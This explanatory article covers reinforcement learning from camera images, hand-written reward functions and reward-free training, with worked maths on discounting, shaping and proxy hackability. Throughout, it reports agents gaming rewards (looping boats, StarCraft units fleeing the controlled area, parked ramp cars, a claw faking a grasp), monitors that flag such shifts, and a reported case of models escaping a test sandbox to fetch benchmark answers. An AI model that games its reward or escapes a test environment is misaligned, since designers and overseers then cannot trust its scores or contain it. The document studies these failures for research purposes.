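# Brittle Reward Functions and Learning to Control from Pixels without Extrinsic Rewards

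## Agents, rewards and camera images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. A person usually writes the rule that computes the reward, and this rule defines the agent's task. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way. The results depend heavily on the rule, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Some researchers have therefore tried training agents without a task reward. These agents first learn how their surroundings behave and how to affect them, either from camera images and their own actions or from recorded video, and people give them a task later.

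For example, a robot arm might have to move a mug from a kitchen counter into the sink beside it, with one fixed camera viewing the scene. Robotics researchers test robots on similar tasks. The simulation framework *RoboCasa365* (2026) includes moving an object from counter to sink among its 65 basic tasks. Its makers modeled 50 kitchen layouts on American homes for sale.

### The loop

At each small time step, the agent receives an observation (here, the current camera image) and chooses an action, such as moving the arm slightly. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, changes in response. The agent then receives a reward and the next observation, and a learning algorithm uses the result to adjust the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. After a success, a failure or a time limit, the scene resets and a new episode begins.

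Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, treat a robot's motors, joints and sensors as part of the environment rather than the agent. They also place the computation of the reward in the environment, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

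What the agent learns to maximise is the return, a sum of present and future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$ in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*. A final reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ to an agent that needs 15 steps to get it, and $0.99^{17} = 0.84$ to one that needs 17. A robot that earns 1 when the mug lands in the sink and 0 otherwise therefore has a mild incentive to be quick. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count, so the robot would have no incentive to reach for the mug.

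Algorithms differ in how they do the adjusting. One simple method, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the return to expect from each situation $s$, and after every step moves it a little towards what has just happened:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that followed and $\eta$ is the size of the correction. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and the estimate for "gripper holds the mug over the sink" is 0.5. The gripper drops the mug into the sink, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends, so the estimate rises to 0.55. In the next episode, the arm moves from "mug halfway to the sink", with an estimate of 0.2, to "mug over the sink". The agent receives no reward, but the estimate for the earlier situation still rises to about 0.23 because the situation that followed has a higher estimate. Over many episodes, the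 value of the final success spreads back to the movements that lead to it. A policy can then favour actions that lead to situations with high estimates. Other methods skip this step and directly raise the probability of actions that preceded a high return.

Only $r$ in these formulas specifies the task. According to the textbook chapter, the reward should therefore express what the designer wants achieved and leave the agent to work out how. The chapter gives the example of a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward in a way that fails the designer's intent.

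### State and observation

The textbook version of the loop usually assumes that the agent receives the state, the true condition of the world. In the kitchen, this would include the mug's position and speed, the angle of every joint in the arm, and whether there is still coffee in the mug. A camera image contains much less information. Murphy distinguishes the hidden state of the world from the observation, which may be partial and noisy, and points out that one image can fit several states. For example, a picture of a door could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. The mug robot has the same problem whenever its gripper blocks the view. Even with a clear view, a mug inside the basin and a mug hovering just in front of it can look nearly alike from a single angle.

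Engineers can give the policy more information about the state, but not the full state. They can feed it the last few images together ("frame stacking"), which reveals motion that a single image cannot. They can also give it a memory of earlier parts of the episode or add a second camera.

A robot has good information about itself, so *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a paper on training camera-based robot policies, separates the robot's state from the object's. Sensors in the robot measure its joint positions and velocities in both training and use. The simulator provides the object's position and velocity during training, but in use the robot has to infer them from camera images.

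### Why pixels make rewards hard to write

The reward rule usually needs the part of the state that the camera does not provide. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.humanoid.humanoid_pick_place* contains a typical rule, for a simulated humanoid robot that puts an apple in a bowl. The program declares success when the apple's position is within 0.05 of the bowl's and the hand is more than 0.125 above the bowl. These positions are variables in the simulator, so the test takes only a few lines of code. The policy receives the bowl's position only if the user has switched on a mode that provides the state. The same arrangement is common in tests of recent AI models. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) has general-purpose models operate a simulated arm using camera images and the robot's own readings, while a checker tests the simulator's state after every control step for conditions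 such as "mug in the microwave, door closed".

A rule for the mug could be similar, giving a reward of 1 if the mug is within 15 centimetres of the middle of the sink and the gripper has let go, and 0 otherwise. In a real kitchen, though, no variable holds the mug's position. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the designer would have to write a function that determines from those numbers whether the mug is in the sink. Nearly all of them change if the sun comes out, even though the mug has not moved, while perhaps one in a hundred changes if the mug slides off the edge of the sink.

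Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the two usual solutions. The designer can build a separate vision system to find the objects or add sensors to the scene. Earlier projects had used thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. Singh and colleagues object that both solutions undermine the purpose of learning from pixels, which was to avoid building a vision system by hand. Some objects are also hard to fit with sensors. According to *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), capturing the full state of a rope or a cloth would require instrumenting every part of it, and food is even harder to instrument.

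A third approach is to train a network to estimate the reward from images. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding DINO*, using 24 simulated tasks whose true rewards were available from the simulator. Their network uses two camera views to reduce the problem of blocked sightlines, and learns to rank situations by reward. It ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale, though that figure comes from the best camera setup and wording for each task. Accuracy fell for larger differences. Two scenes can look alike but have very different rewards, and the network could not identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper, a frame that matters a good deal for the mug robot.

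A simulator can provide much more than positions. *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robots, sets the same task under two regimes. In the standard regime, the agent has to treat the robot as real hardware. It gets camera images, depth on request and the robot's own state, and it has one episode with no reset. In the privileged regime, it can read the position, orientation, size and velocity of every object, and can return to the same state to try any sequence of actions any number of times. In a real kitchen, the mug robot and the designer of its reward are both in the standard regime unless somebody adds sensors.

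### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

All the rewards so far are extrinsic, meaning that they come from outside the agent and specify a task. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience and doesn't specify a task. One of the simplest in Murphy's overview gives the agent $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for reaching a situation it has visited $N(s)$ times, so the reward is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. This reward leads the agent to explore, but in the kitchen it would be the same the first time a mug ended up broken on the floor as the first time one ended up in the sink.

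Murphy sorts intrinsic rewards into those given for learning about the environment and those given for reaching new goals or mastering new skills. The word "intrinsic" can mislead, because a person still chooses the formula, and the reward is still computed outside the agent as the textbook draws the boundary. Intrinsic rewards differ from extrinsic ones only in that their formula doesn't depend on what the owner of the kitchen wants done.

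### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Researchers use "reward-free" and similar terms, such as "unsupervised" and "without rewards", for several different training procedures. The agent does different things in each, so different things can go wrong.

In the most common usage, the agent acts in its environment and learns from an intrinsic reward that isn't tied to any task. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) follows the usual pattern. It first trains policies on objectives of this kind, then finetunes them on a task with a standard algorithm, alongside a policy that starts from scratch. The mug robot would spend the first phase moving its arm and whatever the arm can reach, and would start receiving the reward for putting mugs in the sink in the second phase.

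"Reward-free" can also describe the data. Here the agent learns without acting, from recordings that have no reward labels and often no record of actions either. *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations* (2026) describes an earlier system, APV, that first learned from robot videos to predict what comes next. Such a learned predictor is called a world model. APV's designers then added a second model that takes actions into account, and used both models to learn policies for particular tasks. The mug robot could watch thousands of hours of kitchen video before touching anything, but it would still need to learn what its own motors do and which of the many things people do in kitchens it should do now. The choice of videos also has some influence on what it learns to do, because videos of warehouses would teach it little about sinks.

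The remaining usage covers agents that learn the reward itself, as a measure of how closely a situation matches a goal. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) built an agent called DISCERN that learns only from its observations and actions. It picks an image from its own past, tries to get back to what the image shows within a fixed number of steps, and receives a score between 0 and 1 from a similarity measure that it learns at the same time. In simulated physical control tests, the agent saw only rendered images, and the researchers used the simulator's state only to check whether it had reached its goals. DISCERN learns a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as a second input, so the owner of the mug robot could give it a picture of the mug in the sink. DISCERN also fits the first usage, because it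 generates its own reward while acting.

Singh and colleagues also learn a reward from images, but their method includes the task from the start. A user supplies pictures of successful outcomes, and during training the robot shows the user 25 to 75 more images to label as successes or failures. The designer doesn't have to write a reward rule, but someone must still specify the task.

In each of these procedures, somebody has to supply the task at some point, as a reward in a later phase, a goal image or a set of answers. More data or better algorithms will not remove that step. The kitchen looks the same and obeys the same physics whether its owner wants the mug in the sink, in the cupboard or left alone, so the robot can't work out which to do from anything it learns about the kitchen. Supplying the task later also doesn't ensure that it is specified well. Singh and colleagues warn that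 a policy can lead the robot into situations unlike the images used to train a learned success detector, which may then wrongly classify them as successes.

The extrinsic reward can also discourage unwanted behavior as the agent pursues its goal. The textbook's examples include a small penalty for jerky movement and negative rewards for a robot that bumps into things or gets yelled at. Leaving the extrinsic reward out of training may help safety because the agent has no badly written task rule to exploit. But the agent also has no penalty for breaking the mug, and it may become very capable before anyone has told it what to use that capability for.

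## How hand-written reward functions fail

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race.

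The learning algorithm worked correctly here. The fault came from combining the scoring rule with a course where targets reappear and the lagoon has room to circle. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 such stories, most told by the researchers involved. They point out that the same reward on a slightly different course would probably not have produced the endless circling, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the scoring rule alone.

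Mikayel Samvelyan contributed a similar story to the collection. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark based on the war game StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units, including lost shield points, which is a sensible measure of success in a battle as long as the enemy can't heal. But the Protoss, one of the game's races, can regrow their shields. Against Protoss units, the agents learned to delay the kill, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them down again.

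Removing the extra reward for damage didn't make the agents fight properly either. Jakob Foerster recalls early runs without it in which the rewards went up and the researchers thought training was going well, until they watched the agents play. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in game program then took over and fought the battle for them. The reward in those runs was reasonable, but the environment had a flaw, which the researchers fixed by changing what happened at the boundary.

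### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Stories like these leave open whether a more careful designer could have written a safe proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a mathematical question. Let $R_1$ be the true reward, $R_2$ the proxy, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ the returns that a policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

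$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, no matter how likely training is to move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues defined it this way because nobody can predict well which policies a modern learning algorithm will pass through.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. Rewarding rooms equally when their values differ can also be harmless or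 harmful. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act randomly. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy return and a true return of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. The worse policy therefore gets the higher proxy return.

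Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each situation and action, weighted by how often the policy collects them (with later visits discounted), so it is linear in these visit counts. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Points with the same true return lie on a flat surface, and so do points with the same proxy return. If the two surfaces through some point cross at an angle, the proxy return is higher and the true return lower in a wedge between them. Policies that can act at random fill a whole region of this space, so some of them lie in the wedge. The proxy avoids this only if the surfaces coincide everywhere and it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. (It could also rank them exactly backwards, but that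 is hackable too.) A constant reward is also unhackable because it gives every policy the same return, but the agent can't learn anything from it.

The result still holds among only those policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best, and among only those that act almost without randomness. But for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way, as in the first cleaning example.

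The theorem is strong, but it relies on a very strict definition of hackability. A proxy counts as hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the two differ only slightly and no training run would ever find either. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as policies with a low proxy return and a very high true return. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a solution to climate change and pass it up.

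The theorem implies that a reward isn't safe just because it covers one chore and leaves out everything else the owner cares about. A reward for mugs in the sink is a hackable proxy for everything the owner wants from the kitchen. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents find the bad policies in practice.

### Reward shaping

When the reward designers want is too sparse to learn from, they often add smaller proxy rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) gives CoastRunners as an example, where a reward for hitting blocks along the track made going in circles the best policy. In the 1990s, a simulated bicycle rider rewarded for progress towards a goal similarly learned to ride in a loop.

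The arithmetic behind these loops is simple. Suppose the robot arm from the kitchen example holds a mug ten steps from the sink. Delivering the mug is worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.99. To help the robot learn, the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step towards the sink and gives nothing for a step away from it. A robot that goes straight to the sink collects ten shaping rewards and the delivery reward, which arrives with the tenth step:

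$$\sum_{t=0}^{9} 0.99^t + 10 \times 0.99^9 = 9.56 + 9.14 \approx 18.7$$

A robot that moves one step forward and one step back for ever collects 1 on every second step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

Under this reward function, a policy that waves the mug about and never delivers it gets more reward than one that delivers it. Raising the delivery reward would help here, but the designer would have to work out how large to make it, which depends on the distance and the discount factor.

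Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer picks any function $\Phi(s)$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

To see why this is safe, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

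$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so everything cancels except the two ends. The first term vanishes if the episode goes on forever, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and the potentials are bounded, or if the episode ends at a goal whose potential is zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets this same bonus, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best.

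For the mug, let the potential be minus the distance to the sink, so it is −10 at the start and 0 at the sink. The first step forward now earns $0.99 \times (-9) + 10 = 1.09$, and stepping back again earns $0.99 \times (-10) + 9 = -0.9$. Over an endless loop, these rewards add up to exactly 10 when discounted. The direct route also earns 10 from shaping, as does an arm that never moves. Only the direct route also earns the delivery reward, which brings its total to 19.1, compared with 10 for the other two.

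*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any added reward that is not potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves. The exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which is harmless. Potential-based shaping also fits the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which allows a proxy that ranks policies the same way as the true reward. Shaping preserves that ranking because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

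If a time limit ends the episode far from the goal, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is not zero, and the bonus is no longer the same for every policy. The potential above also uses the distance to the sink, which a camera doesn't measure, though the designer could estimate it roughly from the image. The proof doesn't require $\Phi$ to be accurate, so a poor estimate may slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

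A bigger limitation is that this kind of shaping preserves any mistake in the original reward. The mug rule in the previous section checks only where the mug is and whether the gripper has let go. With a discount factor below 1, the best policy may well be to throw the mug, and no choice of potential will change that. CoastRunners had the same problem. By OpenAI's account, the score came from the targets, so there was no correct underlying reward for shaping to preserve.

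### What happens as agents get better

An agent can exploit a flaw in its reward function only if it can find the flaw. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit such flaws more. They used four simulated environments, in which the agent drives some of the cars on a road network, sets the level of social distancing in a model of the COVID-19 epidemic, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or plays the Atari game Riverraid from raw pixels.

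Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments. Some gave the wrong weight to something that mattered, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little. Others measured the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Others measured the right quantity in too few places, for example by monitoring speed only near a junction. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a designated true reward. To vary the agents' capability, they mostly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

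In five of the nine cases, larger networks ended up with a lower true reward. In four of those five, the reward fell abruptly and the behaviour visibly changed. The clearest example is a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. Small networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Above a certain size, the networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp, a failure that tests of only the smaller networks would have missed. Most of the cars were already on the highway and no longer had to brake for merging cars, so the average speed rose, but the true reward fell because the cars on the ramp never finished their commute.

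Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, where larger networks had done no harm, longer training raised both the proxy and the true reward at first, but then the true reward fell.

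Agents exploited some of these proxies even though the proxy and the true reward usually rose and fell together. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of a policy. In most cases it was strongly positive, even for fully trained agents that were exploiting the proxy. The exception was the highway ramp with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative, so the parked cars may be partly due to a poor proxy. The proxies that correlated most closely with the true reward caused no hacking.

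Whether some of these results count as failures depends on the choice of true reward. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before the public sees any danger, but many epidemiologists might prefer the larger network's policy. For the diabetic patient, the proxy was medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Later work on the same simulator reversed this, with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. The traffic result is more convincing because hardly anyone would defend a policy that leaves cars parked.

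Pan and colleagues tested whether a monitor could catch the sudden changes. They used several simple detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy of moderate ability and flagged large differences. The best result was an 89% chance of rating a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, compared with 50% for guessing. But every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

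### Reward design by trial and error

The proxies in that study were deliberately faulty. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) looked at how rewards go wrong when experts try to get them right. The true measure of a task is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which is hard to learn from. Experts therefore replace it with a denser reward, which they usually find by trying one, training an agent, looking at the result and trying again.

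This procedure can lead to overfitting, a problem familiar from the rest of machine learning. The designer keeps the reward that worked with a particular learning algorithm and settings, such as the size of each update, and it may work only with those. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that people can overfit a reward function in this way, and they found the same overfitting when they watched experts design rewards under controlled conditions. A reward tested thoroughly in one laboratory may therefore fail when another uses it with a different algorithm.

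The experts also tended to judge one step at a time, rewarding each action according to how good it was in that situation. But a learning algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards, and scores that look sensible for each step can add up to a nonsensical total. In the mug example, giving 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back correctly ranks forward steps above backward ones, but it also makes the endless loop worth more than twice as much as the delivery.

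Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, say that experts still design reward functions mostly by trial and error, and propose a more orderly process. The designer lists the objectives of a task and asks why each one matters until only basic ones remain, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". Then the designer finds a way to measure each objective, removes duplicates, and sets the weights by asking a person to choose between hypothetical outcomes. If an agent could game one measurement, Shi and Knox advise adding more, chosen so that the agent could only game them all at once by doing roughly what the designer wants. This is good advice, but such measurements often don't exist for a robot with one camera.

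### Rewards in current use

The faults also occur outside old games. *HumanoidBench* is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, each with a reference reward. Researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh examined some of these rewards in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). They trained 67 policies on rewards written by language models, then graded them with the reference rewards for walking and crawling. Nine policies scored above 75%, but two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged all nine unnatural, with much frantic flailing. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the team wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both reached comparable scores, so the reference rewards don't require the robot to walk or crawl in the ordinary sense.

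A robot that rocks in place is easy to judge, even with only two raters, both from the research team. The same paper gives a more worrying example from a set of simulated care tasks. A robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm, and one policy did well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

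Large general-purpose models show related behaviour. Dharna and colleagues argue that training on internet-scale data has not removed reward hacking and can make it worse, because a more capable model can find more ways to score. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AIs don't do what you want*, recounts an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills in which two models broke out of the isolated test environment and reached the benchmark's solutions on another company's servers. This resembles how the StarCraft agents left the battlefield, though it took far more skill. Because it happened in a test rather than in training, it doesn't show which reward, if any, had taught the models to do it.

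### Keeping the agent close to known behaviour

If nearly every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, one response is to require less of a proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from how designers choose one. Designers think of some ordinary behaviour, such as people driving to work, and pick a measure that correlates with what they want under that behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed means shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues call this ordinary behaviour the base policy, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then means that an agent trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy did.

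This definition explains the parked cars well. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp forever, so the correlation between speed and commuting time doesn't predict what happens if they do. Training leads to such behavior because the proxy can be high while the true reward is very low.

The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to charge the agent for going where the base policy rarely goes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

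$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the new policy's improvement over the base policy on one of the two rewards, true or proxy, and the matching $\sigma$ is that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in how often they take each action in each situation. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 0.4 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 0.25, the bracket is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the true reward must have improved by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the new policy differs more from the base policy and $\chi^2$ is 4, the bracket is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

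Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions, not the situations that follow from them. Small differences in actions can add up to large differences in situations over many steps. For example, an agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time acts almost like the base policy at every step, but the patient's blood sugar still drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's, and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the network can tell them apart.

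They tested the method in three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues, in chatbot training, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
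|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Agents trained on the proxy alone always did worse than the base policy, often disastrously, while agents trained with the penalty always did better. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the agents with the penalty improved on the base policy by about 85% as much as training on the true reward would have. In the epidemic simulation the figure was only about 11%, perhaps because a good policy there has to do things the base policy seldom does.

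These results are good, but Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty strength for each method, which they found by checking the true reward. A real designer doesn't have that reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and try to do without the true reward. They train the agent against the worst reward function that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. Their agents did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues under such worst-case rewards and stayed competitive on the true one. They also found that the earlier method's second network had too little training, which let agents enter situations that the base policy never visits. But the designer still has to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do it. They searched over several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3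 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

Another option is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its corrected reward is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which means that the best policy for the corrected reward is at least as good as the base policy. This guarantee is much weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues showed to be nearly impossible, but it is closer to what a user needs.

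All three methods need a decent base policy. This is easy to get for traffic, since people already drive and researchers have good models of how they do it. A robot learning to use its arm from camera images has no such policy to stay close to. Its early behaviour is more or less random, so a guarantee that it will do no worse offers little protection against damage.

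## Tasks for which no usable reward exists

The remedies in the previous section all start from an existing reward. Many tasks have no usable reward, even when the designer knows exactly what the agent should achieve. Success may be so rare that the agent never receives a reward, nobody may be able to measure success, or there may be too many tasks to write a reward for each.

### Rewards that never arrive

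Suppose an agent chooses among 4 actions at each step, and only one sequence of 20 actions leads to success. An untrained agent that picks at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1.1\times 10^{12}}$$

or about once in a trillion tries. A simulator running a million tries per second would need about 13 days, on average, to produce the first success. A physical robot taking 20 seconds per try would need about 700,000 years. With 30 steps instead of 20, even the simulator would need about 36,500 years.

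The agent learns nothing until its first success. In temporal-difference learning, if every estimate starts at 0 and every reward is 0, every correction is 0. Methods that favour actions that led to a high return also fail, because every episode has the same return.

This example understates the chance of success in one respect, because most real tasks can be completed in many ways. If a million sequences worked, the chance would rise to about one in a million. But a robot arm has far more than four possible movements and may need hundreds of steps to deliver a mug. Designers can add shaping rewards, with the risks already described, or reward the agent for curiosity, which a later section covers.

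NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a well-studied case. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a test for reinforcement learning. To win, which players call ascension, a player has to descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, fetch an amulet, escape through five extremely hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. A program can easily detect ascension, but a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of turns, and a character who dies has to start again in a new dungeon. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that about 0.96% of games on one public server in January 2024 ended in ascension. A reward for ascension alone therefore gives an untrained agent no usable signal.

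Küttler and colleagues recommended using the game's score in the meantime. The score rises with the depth reached, enemies killed and gold collected, among other things. They thought it was a sensible proxy for gradual progress, but doubted that maximising it would be enough to win. They also noted that expert players can win while keeping their score low.

The 2021 NetHack Challenge supported those doubts. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that the organisers ranked entries by ascensions first and median score second. No entry came close to ascending, so the ranking depended on median score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels, repeatedly killing monsters instead of heading for the amulet.

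The competition's report suggests that the agents didn't discover all of this by themselves. It says that staying on the top levels was intentional and lists it among the strategies that teams used to protect their weakest characters, which had a large effect on the median. The top three entries were hand-written programs, and the best entry with a neural network used the network only for fighting. People were therefore gaming the score too. Staying near the surface kept weak characters away from dangerous monsters, but many of them probably starved, because an agent that doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

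The score is a misleading proxy because it can rank a losing game above a winning one. A player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, while the winning program scored above 30,000 in one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, and was still far from ascending. The score still has some value, since human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million points.

Researchers have continued to train agents on the NetHack score. *MaestroMotif* (2024) reports that maximising this score does not match what players value, even when an agent learns by copying an expert. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the change in score as the training reward, but reports progress separately, using a measure based on how often human players who got equally far went on to win.

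### Success that nobody can measure

NetHack's software registers when a player wins, but in a real kitchen the designer has to add sensors or train a success detector to register that the mug task is complete, as the first section explained.

Position sensors would cover only some chores. A plate can be in the right place on the rack and still be greasy. To reward a robot for drying a towel or cooking an egg, the designer would need a different measurement for each task.

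A person can judge most of these things by looking, but people make mistakes too, especially when they see only what the camera shows. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched clips of a robot claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

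Engineers had better tools by 2026, but these tools still needed a source of correct answers. Krack and colleagues' image-based reward network, for example, was trained on a simulator's rewards. General-purpose vision models can judge success without such training, and the next section covers how well they do so.

### Hundreds of tasks

Even when a reward is possible, designing one for each new task is slow and error-prone, as Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*. It requires knowledge of the task and access to object positions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent must then explore and practise again each time. Mendonca and colleagues instead trained agents without any task rewards and tested them on 40 goals given as images, including robot poses and kitchen chores.

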